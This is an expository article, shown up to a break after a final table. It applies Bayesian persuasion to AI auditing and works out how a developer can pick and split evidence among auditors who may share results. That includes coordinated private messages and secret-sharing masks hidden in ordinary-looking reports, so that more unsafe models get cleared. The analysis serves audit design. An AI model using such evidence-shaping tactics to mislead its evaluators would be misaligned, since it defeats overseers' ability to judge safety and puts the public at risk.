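# Can an AI developer shape the findings of auditors who see each other's results? Bayesian persuasion on observation networks

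## What is Bayesian persuasion, and how does an AI audit fit its terms?

Bayesian persuasion is a branch of game theory that studies how far one party can influence another's decision just by choosing what evidence the other will get, without payments or lies. The person deciding is rational, knows how the evidence came about, and knows that the other party designed it to produce a particular answer. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) reviews applications that range from school grades and bank stress tests to medical research and policing.

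AI auditing has a similar structure. A company that wants to release a model supplies much of the evidence that outside evaluators use to judge whether the model is safe. Several evaluators may examine the same model, with or without seeing each other's results. How much the company can gain from its choice of evidence depends partly on which evaluators see each other's results.

The founding example, from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), involves a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the truth and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor decides which forensic tests to order, whom to subpoena and what to ask, and must by law report the results. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to conviction 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor does better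 with a less precise investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 percent of defendants, despite knowing that 70 percent of all defendants are innocent.

### One developer, one auditor

In an AI audit, the developer takes the prosecutor's place and the auditor takes the judge's. The AI model is either safe or unsafe. Before seeing any evidence, both parties assign a probability of 1/3 to the model being safe, which is the prior. The auditor approves the model if this probability, updated on the evidence, reaches at least 1/2, the approval threshold. An auditor who considers wrongful approval and wrongful rejection equally bad will have this threshold. The developer wants approval whether or not the model is safe.

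The developer first picks a disclosure policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible message if the model is safe and if it is unsafe. The auditor learns the rule. A message is then drawn with the probabilities the rule sets for the model's actual state. The auditor reads the message, revises its belief and decides. The developer cannot depart from the rule once it knows the facts, a restriction that is called commitment in the theory.

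The policy is like a test suite with two results, pass and fail. The developer reports the result honestly and can choose only how thorough the tests are. Suppose that every safe model passes and that a share *b* of unsafe models pass too. After a pass, by Bayes' rule, the auditor's belief that the model is safe equals the probability that a model is safe and passes, divided by the probability that a model passes.

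$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\tfrac13 \times 1}{\tfrac13 \times 1 + \tfrac23 \times b} = \frac{1}{1+2b}$$

After a fail the belief is zero, because safe models never fail. The developer's problem is to choose *b*.

| Share of unsafe models that pass | Auditor's belief after a pass | Probability of approval | How often the auditor decides correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full truth) | 1 | 1/3 | always |
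| 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3/4 | 2/5 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 (no information) | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Approval becomes more likely as the test gets easier, until half of unsafe models pass (*b* = 1/2). At that point the auditor is exactly on the threshold. If the test were any easier, a pass would no longer persuade the auditor, and the chance of approval would collapse. *Rationalizable Persuasion* (Shimoji, 2016) gives the general formula for a threshold of 1/2: the bad case should produce the good message with probability prior/(1 − prior), which is 1/2 here and 3/7 in the courtroom.

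So the developer can double its chances, from 1/3 to 2/3. No policy can do better, even one with more grades than pass and fail, because a rational person's beliefs must average out to the prior. If the auditor could foresee that the evidence would on average leave it more than 1/3 confident that a model is safe, it would already have grounds to be more confident than that. For example, suppose 100 out of 300 models are safe. Under the developer's best policy, 200 models pass, including all 100 safe ones, so the auditor correctly gives each of the 200 a 1/2 chance of being safe. It gives the other 100 no chance, since none of them is safe. Its average belief across all 300 is therefore 1/3, the same as the prior.

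Let *q* be the probability that the auditor approves under a given policy. The auditor's belief is at least 1/2 when it approves and at least 0 otherwise, so its average belief is at least *q*/2. That average must equal 1/3, so *q* is at most 2/3, whatever the policy.

Kamenica and Gentzkow find the answer with a graph, using a method that also covers much more complicated cases. The graph plots the developer's chance of approval against the auditor's belief. The chance is 0 for beliefs below 1/2 and 1 for beliefs of 1/2 or more. If a policy leads to two possible beliefs, the developer's overall chance of approval is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the two corresponding points on the graph. The line that is highest at the prior of 1/3 runs from belief 0 to belief 1/2, and its height there is 2/3. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse of the averaging rule, that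 every spread of beliefs that averages to the prior has a policy that produces it. The auditor's rationality therefore limits the developer only by requiring that the beliefs average to the prior.

### Why the auditor goes along with it

It can look as if the auditor has made a mistake. Half the models it approves are unsafe, and it knows this. But consider its position after a pass. The model in front of it is as likely to be safe as not, and rejecting would be wrong just as often as approving. Indignation about how the developer chose the tests doesn't alter those odds. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that a receiver who is exactly indifferent does what the sender wants. Little hangs on it. If 49 percent of unsafe models pass instead of 50, the auditor strictly prefers to approve, and the developer still gets approval 66 percent of the time.)

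The last column of the table is more troubling, because it shows that the auditor is no more accurate under the developer's best policy than with no evidence. With no evidence, the auditor would reject everything and be right two times in three. Under the developer's best policy, the approval rate rises from zero to 2/3 but the auditor is still right two times in three, so the developer gets all the benefit of the information.

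If an auditor could commit in advance to rejecting any model it was not certain about, the developer's best reply would be to reveal everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow note this in a remark on models in which the receiver, like the sender, can commit. The receiver in their own model can't commit, so she looks at the evidence and takes whichever action is best at that moment.

A developer has much less room to influence an auditor who sets a strict threshold because the harms are catastrophic. Suppose the auditor regards a wrongful approval as nine times worse than a wrongful rejection. Its threshold is then 0.9, so the developer can get only one in 18 unsafe models approved. The auditor approves about 37 percent of the time, barely above the 33 percent expected if the audit revealed the full truth. In general, the highest approval rate the developer can achieve is the prior divided by the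 threshold, as long as the prior is the smaller of the two. The doubling from 1/3 to 2/3 therefore depends on the auditor being fairly lenient.

### What evaluators are and what they receive

Third-party AI evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or check its safety claims. They include nonprofits such as METR and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define an audit as rigorous verification of a developer's claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against standards, with deep access to non-public information. By that definition, no frontier AI auditing yet existed when they surveyed the field in December 2025. Most evaluators had black-box access, meaning they could only send a model prompts and read its answers. "Auditor" here covers both existing evaluators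 and the stronger kind that Brundage and colleagues propose.

A few evaluators have since gained deeper access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators that would work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists three kinds of things such evaluators need: infrastructure and models, staff who can answer questions, and internal documents, including the developer's own safety results. The developer produced much of this evidence or decides whether to hand it over.

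The terms of the theory map onto an audit as follows.

| Term | In an audit | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (sender) | The company that built the model and wants it cleared | Developers also use outside tests to find faults, which they then fix |
| Auditor (receiver) | An outside evaluator | Most evaluators write reports and have no power to approve or reject |
| Safe or unsafe | Whether the model meets the standard for release | Risk comes in degrees and in several kinds |
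| Prior | What everyone believes before the evidence | Evaluators may start from different beliefs |
| Disclosure policy | The choice of tests to run and of models, transcripts and documents to share | Terms of access are mostly confidential |
| Message | What one auditor actually receives | An auditor with access to the model can also produce its own evidence |
| Approval threshold | How sure an auditor must be | It depends on how each auditor weighs the two kinds of error |

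The split into safe and unsafe raises a further problem, since no test available today could establish for certain that a model is safe. Kamenica and Gentzkow allow the "state of the world" to be the result of the most informative test the sender could run. "Safe" then means that the model would pass the developer's best possible evaluation, and the disclosure policy determines how much less informative the actual evidence is than that evaluation. The mathematics still applies, but its interpretation is weaker, because even full disclosure leaves open whatever the best evaluation would miss.

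In an audit, the sender is the company, which has the evidence and a stake in the outcome, while the AI system is what the auditors examine. Other work treats the AI as the sender. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses Bayesian persuasion to analyze how much a human user can lose when a misaligned AI chooses what to reveal, and Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, train language models to play the sender.

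### What one auditor can see of another's work

"Seeing each other's results" could mean three different things. An auditor might see the evidence another auditor received, such as test scores and transcripts. It might see only whether the other auditor approved. Or it might see a published report, which summarises some of the evidence and may omit the rest.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a project in which the public will see much less than the auditor does. Transluce's evidence includes internal evaluations, transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and the raw chains of thought in which a model works through a problem. Its complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public gets a report that will omit results on models OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI may request further redactions.

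In the pass-or-fail example, anyone who knows the policy can infer an auditor's evidence (the message) from the conclusion (the verdict), because a pass leads to approval and a fail leads to rejection. This isn't always possible when there are more messages than verdicts. If "excellent" and "adequate" both lead to approval, a colleague who sees only the approval cannot tell which message the auditor received. Unless the text says otherwise, an auditor who "sees" another's result sees the message itself.

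### Three auditors

In the running example, three auditors examine the same AI model. Each starts with a prior of 1/3 and approves if their belief is at least 1/2. The quota, meaning the number of approvals needed to clear the model, is two. The observation network specifies which auditors see which others' messages. The developer's value is the highest probability of clearance that any disclosure policy can achieve under that network.

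When all three auditors see the same evidence, they end with the same belief, because they start from the same belief and read the same messages. Either all approve or none does, so the quota makes no difference and the developer faces the same problem as with one auditor. The developer's value is 2/3, which is the public value.

The private value is the developer's value when each auditor sees only its own message. It is at least 2/3, because the developer can send all three auditors the same message. The one-auditor calculation can't determine how much higher it is. Kamenica and Gentzkow's method extends easily to separate messages when the sender cares about each receiver's action on its own. But under a quota of two, a single approval is worthless to the developer and a third adds nothing, so the developer's value depends on how often at least two auditors approve together.

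All of this rests on five assumptions, and in AI auditing each of them is open to question.

- The developer keeps to its disclosure policy. If it could replace a fail with a pass after seeing the result, it always would. The auditor would then learn nothing from a pass, stay at 1/3 and reject. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating with a single receiver gains the sender more than commitment does, so the one-auditor figure of 2/3 is a ceiling for developers with less power to bind themselves.
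- The developer controls all the evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention the unexpected witness who comes forward in mid-trial. An auditor that the developer has brought exactly to 1/2 has no margin, and a single unfavourable finding from elsewhere is enough to turn its approval into a rejection.
- Everyone knows the observation network. The developer designs its messages around who will compare notes with whom, and the auditors interpret their messages in the same light.
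- The auditors want only to be right. They don't worry about losing future access, pleasing a client or standing apart from their colleagues.
- The quota is fixed, and so is the panel. Two approvals out of three clear the model, and the developer can neither change that number nor choose who sits on the panel.

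## How much does a developer gain by showing each auditor different evidence?

With three auditors who share nothing, a prior of 1/3 and a quota of two, a developer can win clearance five times in six, compared with four in six if it shows all three the same evidence. Under the better policy, the developer sends all three auditors a favourable message about every safe model and, for most unsafe models, sends a favourable message to exactly two of them. The full policy follows, with the expected numbers for 300 models, of which 100 are safe.

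| Who gets the favourable message | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Models out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three auditors | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Auditors 1 and 2 only | 0 | 1/4 | 50 |
| Auditors 1 and 3 only | 0 | 1/4 | 50 |
| Auditors 2 and 3 only | 0 | 1/4 | 50 |
| Nobody | 0 | 1/4 | 50 |

Auditor 1 receives the favourable message for all 100 safe models and for 100 unsafe ones, 50 alongside auditor 2 and 50 alongside auditor 3. Half of its favourable messages concern safe models, so when it reads one, it puts the probability that the model is safe at exactly 1/2, just enough for approval. The same calculation applies to the other two auditors. An auditor who gets the unfavourable message knows that the model is unsafe and rejects it. The panel therefore approves every model except the 50 in the last row, which is 250 out of 300, or 5/6. Kerman, Herings and Karos (2020) work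 through this case with the same numbers in *Persuading Strategic Voters* and prove that no other policy does better.

### Where the extra clearances come from

As with shared evidence, each auditor approves 200 of every 300 models, half of those it approves are unsafe, and its verdicts are right two times in three. It therefore couldn't tell the two policies apart by checking its own approval and error rates, even years later.

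Private messages get more unsafe models approved because they let the developer spread out the three auditors' mistakes. Each auditor can wrongly approve at most 100 unsafe models before favourable messages stop persuading it, so the developer has 300 wrongful approvals to use across the panel. With shared evidence, all three auditors wrongly approve the same 100 models. Each model needs only two approvals, so the third is wasted. With private messages, the developer uses just two wrongful approvals per model and gets 150 unsafe models through. These pass by two votes to one and another 50 are rejected unanimously, much as a party that gerrymanders wins many districts narrowly and loses a few heavily.

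The panel is right about the 100 safe models and the 50 unsafe ones it rejects, or half of all the models. With shared evidence it would be right about two-thirds of them, and so would a panel that saw no evidence and rejected everything. Each of the three auditors is right two-thirds of the time, but their majority vote is less accurate than rejecting every model without an audit.

### The general formula

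The same calculation works for any number of auditors. Let *p* be the prior, *n* the number of auditors and *k* the quota, with the approval threshold still at 1/2.

As in the one-auditor case, the developer can mislead any single auditor about at most a fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) of unsafe models. In the running example, this is 1/2. *Computational Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko and Barman, 2016) calls this limit the receiver's "persuasion level" and describes it as the highest probability with which the sender can lie to that receiver.

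Now add up the limits. An unsafe model can collect, on average, at most *n* × *p*/(1 − *p*) approvals. Clearing it takes at least *k* of them, so the panel can clear at most a fraction (*n*/*k*) × *p*/(1 − *p*) of unsafe models. Adding the safe models, all of which the panel clears, gives

$$\text{private value} = p + (1-p)\times\frac{n}{k}\times\frac{p}{1-p} = p\times\frac{n+k}{k}$$

or 1, if the formula gives more than 1. The developer can reach this ceiling. When the model is safe, it sends everyone the favourable message. When the model is unsafe, it picks *k* auditors at random and misleads those *k* as often as the limit permits, and otherwise it misleads nobody.

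Kerman and colleagues state this formula as a theorem in their journal article *Persuading Sincere and Strategic Voters* (2023). Kerman and Tenev point out in *Persuading Communicating Voters* (2022) that it also follows from a more general result in Arieli and Babichenko's *Private Bayesian persuasion* (2019). Arieli and Babichenko's receivers each want their own action to be right, whereas Kerman and colleagues' voters want the outcome of the vote to be right. The calculation is the same as long as everyone votes for what they believe.

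### The quota decides how much privacy is worth

With three auditors and a prior of 1/3, the public value is 2/3 whatever the quota. The private value depends on it heavily.

| Approvals needed | Share of unsafe models the panel clears | Private value | Gain over public value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | all | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 of 3 | 3/4 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| 3 of 3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |

When one approval is enough, the developer can get every model approved. It sends the favourable message about each unsafe model to one auditor chosen at random. An auditor who receives a favourable message is 60 percent confident that the model is safe, which is more than approval requires.

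When every auditor can block the model, private messages gain the developer nothing. An unsafe model needs wrongful approvals from all three auditors, so none is surplus. The best private policy misleads all three together or none of them, which amounts to showing everyone the same evidence. This holds for a panel of any size, since *n*/*k* is 1 when the quota *k* equals the panel size *n*. A unanimity rule thus removes the advantage of private messages without requiring auditors to share anything, though the developer still gets the 2/3 it could get with public messages.

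Adding auditors doesn't change the developer's gain if the quota rises in proportion, because only the ratio of *n* to *k* matters. Four approvals out of six give the developer exactly what two out of three do. Under simple majority, the developer gains more from a bigger panel because the quota is a smaller share of the panel, falling towards half. The developer gets 2/3 with one auditor, 5/6 with three, 8/9 with five and 14/15 with nine. *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* (Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi, 2025) illustrates the case of nine with a software company that needs five of nine potential clients to adopt its product.

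The developer's success also depends on the auditors' prior. If clearance takes two approvals out of three and auditors start out believing that 40 percent of models are safe, the formula reaches 1, which means the developer could get every model cleared, including all the unsafe ones.

### Privacy without coordination gains nothing here

To gain from showing each auditor different evidence, the developer has to coordinate the three messages. Suppose instead that it runs a separate test for each auditor. A safe model passes every test, and an unsafe model passes each one with probability 1/2, independently of the others. After a pass, each auditor again believes the model is safe with probability 1/2. But an unsafe model passes two or more of the tests only half the time, so the developer's chance of clearance is 2/3, the same as with shared evidence.

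The developer can't improve on that while the auditors' results stay independent. Dughmi and Xu (2016) prove in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* that, with two possible states, the best independent policy misleads each receiver as often as possible. They say private messages can both inform receivers and coordinate their behaviour, and in the running example the whole gain comes from coordination. At a slightly lower prior, independent private messages do worse than public ones. Kerman and colleagues consider a government that needs two votes out of three and starts from a prior of 0.3. It wins 58 percent of the time with independent private messages, 60 percent with public ones and 75 percent with coordinated private ones.

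This comparison also depends on the quota. With independent tests, the developer gets 11/12 if it needs one approval, which is close to the maximum, but only 5/12 if it needs three, which is well below the public value. A rule requiring a separate, independent test for each auditor's evidence would therefore be most useful alongside a high quota.

Coordinating the auditors' evidence need not look sinister. Kerman and colleagues describe a government that hires an honest economist, who reports to one randomly chosen committee member, and a partisan one, who reports to the other two. A developer could do the same with two test suites. Only safe models pass the rigorous suite, while all safe models and three-quarters of unsafe ones pass the lenient suite. The developer gives the rigorous result to one randomly chosen auditor and the lenient result to the other two, which produces exactly the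 probabilities in the first table.

A pass known to come from the lenient suite would persuade no auditor, because it would leave them only 40 percent confident that the model is safe. The lenient suite works because auditors can't tell which suite their result came from. One pass in six comes from the rigorous suite, which only safe models pass, and that raises an auditor's confidence to 50 percent, which is enough to persuade them. If the results were labelled, the two auditors with the lenient result would reject every model and the panel would clear nothing. The developer therefore has to hide which auditor got which suite, but it can disclose the policy and the existence of the other auditors.

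### Stricter auditors

Now let the approval threshold be any level *t*. An auditor who approves only at a belief of *t* or more will tolerate (1 − *t*)/*t* unsafe models for every safe one. At a threshold of 1/2 that is one for one, and at 0.9 it is one for nine. The rest of the derivation goes through as before:

$$\text{private value} = p\left[1+\frac{n}{k}\times\frac{1-t}{t}\right]$$

again with a maximum of 1. Setting *k* equal to *n* gives the public value, *p*/*t*. For three auditors, two approvals and a prior of 1/3, the values are as follows.

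| Approval threshold | Public value | Private value | Gain from privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| 0.75 | 0.444 | 0.500 | 0.056 |
| 0.9 | 0.370 | 0.389 | 0.019 |
| 0.99 | 0.337 | 0.338 | 0.002 |

So when auditors are strict, private messages raise the developer's overall chance of clearance only slightly. But they multiply the number of unsafe models cleared by *n*/*k*, which is 1.5 here, at every threshold in the table. Suppose 900 of 2,700 models are safe and the threshold is 0.9. The panel clears 100 unsafe models with shared evidence and 150 with private messages. With private messages, one in seven of the models it clears is unsafe, even though each auditor approves only when it is 90 percent sure. Where a single unsafe release could be catastrophic, the 50 percent increase in unsafe clearances is probably more relevant than the small rise in overall clearance.

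Making one of the three auditors strict removes most of the gain from privacy. If two keep a threshold of 1/2 and the third moves to 0.9, the public value stays at 2/3, because the two lenient auditors can clear a model without the third. The private value drops from 0.833 to about 0.685, so the gain from privacy is again only about 0.02. The developer can rarely mislead the strict auditor, so it has to mislead the two lenient ones together nearly every time instead of rotating among pairs.

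These auditors differ only in how cautious they are. Private messages can help the sender far more when receivers disagree about which outcome is right in which circumstances. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) contains an example with seven voters in which private messages always win a majority and public messages never can. This can happen when no single belief would lead most of the voters to support the sender's candidate.

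### Auditors who care about the panel's decision

So far each auditor has considered only whether the model is more likely safe than not. Suppose instead that an auditor wants the panel to decide correctly, knows the developer's policy, and has just received a favourable message. If the model is safe, the other two auditors have also received favourable messages and will clear it however this auditor votes. If the model is unsafe, exactly one of the other two has received a favourable message, so this auditor's vote decides the outcome. Its approval changes the outcome only when the model is unsafe, so it should reject.

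Voting theorists call this the swing voter's curse. If auditor 1 acted on it by rejecting everything while the others carried on as before, the panel would still approve all 100 safe models, but only the 50 unsafe ones that auditors 2 and 3 both approve. The panel would be right five times in six instead of half the time. Auditor 1's own verdicts would be no less accurate than before, since rejecting everything is right two times in three. But if all three auditors reasoned this way and rejected everything, the panel would reject the safe models too.

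Kerman and colleagues therefore look for the best policy under which voters who care about the outcome have no reason to depart from their own beliefs. The solution is to mislead one more voter than the quota requires, so that no single vote is ever decisive. With three auditors and a quota of two, that means misleading all three at once, and the developer is back to the public value of 2/3. Larger panels leave it some of the gain. With five auditors and a quota of three, its value falls from 8/9 to 3/4, still above 2/3. (There is also an equilibrium in which everyone approves whatever the evidence, since no one vote can then change the result. Kerman and colleagues set it aside as unappealing.)

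*Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers* (Wang, 2015) finds that private persuasion never leaves the sender better off than public persuasion, and may leave it worse off. This is compatible with the 5/6, which depends on coordinated messages and straightforward voters. In Wang's model, the sender can't coordinate messages because each voter gets a separate observation from the same test, and the voters aren't straightforward because they care about the collective decision.

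The more realistic kind of auditor depends on the institution. An evaluator that publishes a report under its own name will probably be judged on whether the report was right, and this is close to the simple voting that produces the 5/6. Members of a committee that votes on release have more reason to consider when their own vote would decide the outcome.

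## Which sharing arrangements limit the developer, and which do not?

In the running example, private messages raise the developer's chance of clearance from 2/3 to 5/6. The developer loses all of that gain if one of the three auditors reads everything another reads, but can keep all of it in an arrangement where every message has two readers. The amount of sharing therefore does not reliably show how much it limits the developer.

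A better guide is *information domination*. One auditor information-dominates another if it sees every message that the other sees, and possibly more.

### One auditor who reads another's file

Suppose auditor A dominates auditor B, and the third auditor, C, may see anything or nothing. There are 300 models, of which 100 are safe, and the developer may use any disclosure policy. The models that A or B approves fall into two groups.

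- **Models that B approves.** B approves only when it is at least 50 percent confident, so at least half of these models are safe.
- **Models that B rejects and A approves.** A has read everything B has read, so it can work out that B rejects these models. It is at least 50 percent confident all the same, so at least half of these models are safe too.

No model belongs to both groups, and unsafe models can't outnumber safe ones in the two combined. Only 100 safe models exist, so at most 100 of the 200 unsafe models get an approval from A or B. Clearance takes two of three approvals, and C can supply only one, so every unsafe model the panel clears must be among those 100. The panel therefore clears at most 100 safe models and 100 unsafe ones, or 200 of the 300. The developer can reach this figure by showing everyone the same evidence, so the developer's value is exactly 2/3.

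The argument fails at the second group when messages are private. Under the policy that achieves 5/6, auditor 1 approves 50 models that auditor 2 rejects, and all 50 are unsafe. Auditor 1 can't tell them from the 150 models that both approve, 100 of which are safe. If it could read auditor 2's messages, it could identify the 50.

The proof also works for stricter auditors. If the approval threshold is *t*, at least a share *t* of each group is safe, and the developer's value falls to the prior divided by *t*, which is again the public value.

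A dominating pair among three auditors requires very little sharing. If two of them swap messages, each dominates the other. If one swaps messages with both colleagues, it dominates both. Even one-way access is enough, because an auditor who reads a colleague's only message dominates that colleague, who may not know the message was read.

Each auditor reads its own message and may also read either, both or neither of the other two, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 arrangements. A dominating pair exists in 61 of them. The exceptions are the arrangement with no sharing and the two one-way rings, in which each auditor reads one colleague's message and sends its own message to the other.

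The effect of domination also depends on the quota. In a panel of three, it limits the developer only when the quota is two. Suppose A and B swap messages and C stays apart. If one approval is enough to clear a model, the developer can persuade A and B about half of the unsafe models and C about the other half. It then gets every model cleared, just as it would if nobody shared. If all three must approve, the developer gains nothing from private messages in the first place, so it loses nothing when A and B share.

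### The general theorem

Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion*, prove a result for any number of receivers. They describe an arrangement as a list of channels and a record of who reads which channel. Arrangement X is at least as good for the sender as arrangement Y, whatever the prior and the preferences of the sender and receivers, if and only if every dominating pair in X is also a dominating pair in Y.

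All arrangements without a dominating pair are therefore as good for the sender as fully private messages. No arrangement can be better, because a sender with private channels can give each receiver whatever that receiver would have read under any other arrangement. Galperti and Perego (2020), in *Information Systems*, make the related point that a sender can imitate extra sharing but can't undo it. They contrast information with money, because a central authority could cancel out payments between the players but can't take back leaked information.

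Babichenko and colleagues credit Galperti and Perego with a closely similar theorem, which they had found earlier and independently.

If no auditor dominates another, the developer gets its full private value in every problem, whatever the prior and whatever the developer and auditors want, even when auditors care about one another's decisions. If there is a dominating pair, the theorem implies only that the pair reduces the developer's value in *some* problem. The example with a quota of one shows that the reduction can be zero, and Kerman and colleagues construct larger networks in which the developer reaches the private value despite dominating pairs. Finding the reduction for a particular panel and quota still requires a calculation like the one above.

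Because the theorem is about channels, one auditor can dominate another even if they never talk. An evaluator who receives a developer's standard evidence package plus some internal documents dominates an evaluator who receives only the package. The developer could end the domination by giving the second evaluator a single document that the first doesn't get. Galperti and Perego give a similar example, in which a startup has to test its product through independent labs that report to two banks. If one lab reports to both banks and another reports only to the second bank, the second bank dominates the first. If a third lab reports only to the first bank, neither bank dominates, and the startup can again inform each one privately.

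### A ring in which every message has two readers

Suppose auditor 1 also reads auditor 2's message, auditor 2 reads auditor 3's, and auditor 3 reads auditor 1's. No auditor dominates another, so by the theorem the developer's value should be 5/6.

The private policy fails here if the developer sends its messages unchanged. Whenever two auditors get favourable messages about an unsafe model, one of them also sees the third auditor's unfavourable message, learns that the model is unsafe, and rejects it. No unsafe model then gets the two approvals it needs, so the developer's chance of clearance drops to 1/3, half of what it could get with public evidence. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) shows how a single leaked message can undermine a private policy in this way.

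The remedy is to encrypt the messages. *Games with information constraints* (Galperti and Perego, 2025) gives the simplest case, in which the truth is either 0 or 1. One person learns the result of a coin toss, also written as 0 or 1. A second person learns only whether the coin toss matches the truth. Neither learns anything about the truth from their own message, because a match is as likely as a mismatch whether the truth is 0 or 1. Anyone who reads both messages can work out the truth.

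In the ring, the developer draws a recommendation for each auditor using the private policy's probabilities, writing 1 for "approve" and 0 for "reject". It then tosses three coins. To mask a recommendation with a coin, it flips the digit if the coin shows 1 and keeps it if the coin shows 0. Each message has two digits.

| Message | First digit | Second digit | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditor 1's recommendation, masked with coin 1 | Coin 3 | Auditors 1 and 3 |
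| 2 | Auditor 2's recommendation, masked with coin 2 | Coin 1 | Auditors 2 and 1 |
| 3 | Auditor 3's recommendation, masked with coin 3 | Coin 2 | Auditors 3 and 2 |

Auditor 1 reads messages 1 and 2. Message 1 contains its own masked recommendation and message 2 contains coin 1, so it can remove the mask. It also sees auditor 2's masked recommendation and coin 3, but both are random noise to it, because coin 2 and the recommendation masked by coin 3 are in message 3, which it doesn't read. The same pattern holds for auditor 2, who reads messages 2 and 3, and auditor 3, who reads messages 3 and 1.

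For example, suppose the model is unsafe, the developer wants auditors 1 and 2 to approve and auditor 3 to reject, and the coins come up 1, 0 and 1. The three messages are then 01, 11 and 10. Auditor 1's message starts with 0. Auditor 1 sees from message 2 that coin 1 shows 1, so it flips the 0 to 1 and approves. Auditor 2's message starts with 1 and coin 2 shows 0, so auditor 2 keeps the 1 and also approves. Auditor 3's message starts with 1 and coin 3 shows 1, so auditor 3 flips the 1 to 0 and rejects.

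Each auditor learns only its own recommendation. Its belief is therefore the same as if it had received the message privately, and the developer gets its 5/6.

To hide auditor 1's recommendation from another reader, the developer has to put the coin somewhere that auditor 1 looks and the other reader doesn't. Such a place exists unless there is domination, meaning that the other reader sees everything auditor 1 sees. Babichenko and colleagues build their proof on this observation, with a separate random key for each unwanted reader.

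Cryptographers call this technique secret sharing. Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently invented it in 1979 to split a secret into pieces that are useless individually but reveal the secret when enough of them are combined. Here the pieces are the documents on an auditor's reading list, and each auditor has a different secret.

The technique needs few documents. A developer facing six auditors can produce four documents, W, X, Y and Z, and give each auditor a different pair: WX, WY, WZ, XY, XZ or YZ. Every document has three readers, but no auditor reads everything that another does. The developer does as well as with six private channels, so if the quota is four out of six, its value is again 5/6. Babichenko and colleagues show that four is the minimum for six auditors, and the number grows slowly, with eight documents being enough for 70 auditors.

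A code with only two possible values per message doesn't always give the sender its full private payoff, though. Haghtalab and colleagues study three receivers in the same ring who demand different amounts of evidence. With up to three values per message, the sender gets its full private payoff of 2.25, but a computer search through all the two-value codes found nothing better than 2.125.

### When auditors pass on what they read

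The ring works for the developer only if sharing stops after one step, meaning auditor 1 reads what the developer sent to auditor 2 but doesn't learn from auditor 2 what the developer sent to auditor 3.

Galperti and Perego instead assume that if a chain of links of any length leads from one person to another, the second learns the first one's message. In the ring, message 3 goes to auditor 2 and then to auditor 1, and the other messages go round in the same way. Every auditor ends up with all three messages, and the developer's value returns to 2/3.

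The developer would do even worse if it kept using the coded messages. Each auditor would see all three messages and could decode all three recommendations. Only safe models come with three recommendations to approve, so the panel would approve all the safe models and no others. The developer's best response to onward sharing is to drop the code and use the ordinary public policy.

When auditors pass everything on, any link creates a dominating pair, because an auditor who hears from a colleague gets that colleague's message and everything the colleague has received from others. Of the 64 arrangements for three auditors, only the one without sharing still gives the developer 5/6.

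Kerman and colleagues assume one-step sharing, but they point out that this loses little generality. If messages travel two steps, one can add a direct link wherever a two-step path exists, and then analyse the network as before. In the ring, this adds the three missing links and makes the network complete. Applying the domination test to a real panel therefore requires knowing which auditors can see a colleague's evidence and whether they may pass it on.

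Real auditors might pass on only part of what they know, talk over several rounds, or hold back when it suits them. Such behaviour is hard to analyse directly, but Galperti and Perego's 2020 paper bounds its effect on the sender. If the sender can write to every receiver and knows how they will share, it does worst when they forward everything and best when they stay silent. So whatever the three auditors in the ring pass along its links, the developer's value lies between 2/3 (full forwarding) and 5/6 (silence).

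### Coded messages and readable evidence

A masked message is a string of random digits, whereas an auditor expects test scores, transcripts and internal memos, which mean something to anyone who reads them. Galperti and Perego regard secret sharing as a proof technique and do not predict that anyone provides information in this form. Their closest real example is dog whistling in politics, where a speaker uses coded language that only some listeners understand, perhaps because they learned the key elsewhere. Haghtalab and colleagues mostly study plain recommendations, partly because these are simple and easy to interpret.

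A developer could, in principle, build a mask out of ordinary-looking documents. Suppose one report compares two systems under neutral labels and shows that system A passed and system B failed. A second document identifies the audited system as A. If the developer assigns the labels at random and always chooses a comparison system with the opposite result, neither document alone is evidence about the audited system, but the two together reveal its result. Neutral labels have legitimate uses in testing, so the report need not arouse suspicion.

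The disguise would be fragile, because transcripts attached to the report might reveal which system wrote them, especially to an auditor who can query the model. An auditor given a results table without a key would presumably ask for it. Both are good reasons to doubt that a developer could get the full 5/6 from a ring of competent evaluators.

They are weaker reasons to think the ring is harmless, because the developer can get part of the gain with evidence that anyone can read. Suppose the three messages are test reports, each marked pass or fail, and each auditor in the ring reads two of them and approves if at least one is a pass. The developer arranges the results as follows for 900 models, 300 of them safe. Where one report differs from the other two, the one that differs is chosen at random.

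| Results in the three reports | Safe models | Unsafe models | Approvals per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes, one fail | 300 | 0 | 3 |
| One pass, two fails | 0 | 300 | 2 |
| Three passes | 0 | 100 | 3 |
| Three fails | 0 | 200 | 0 |

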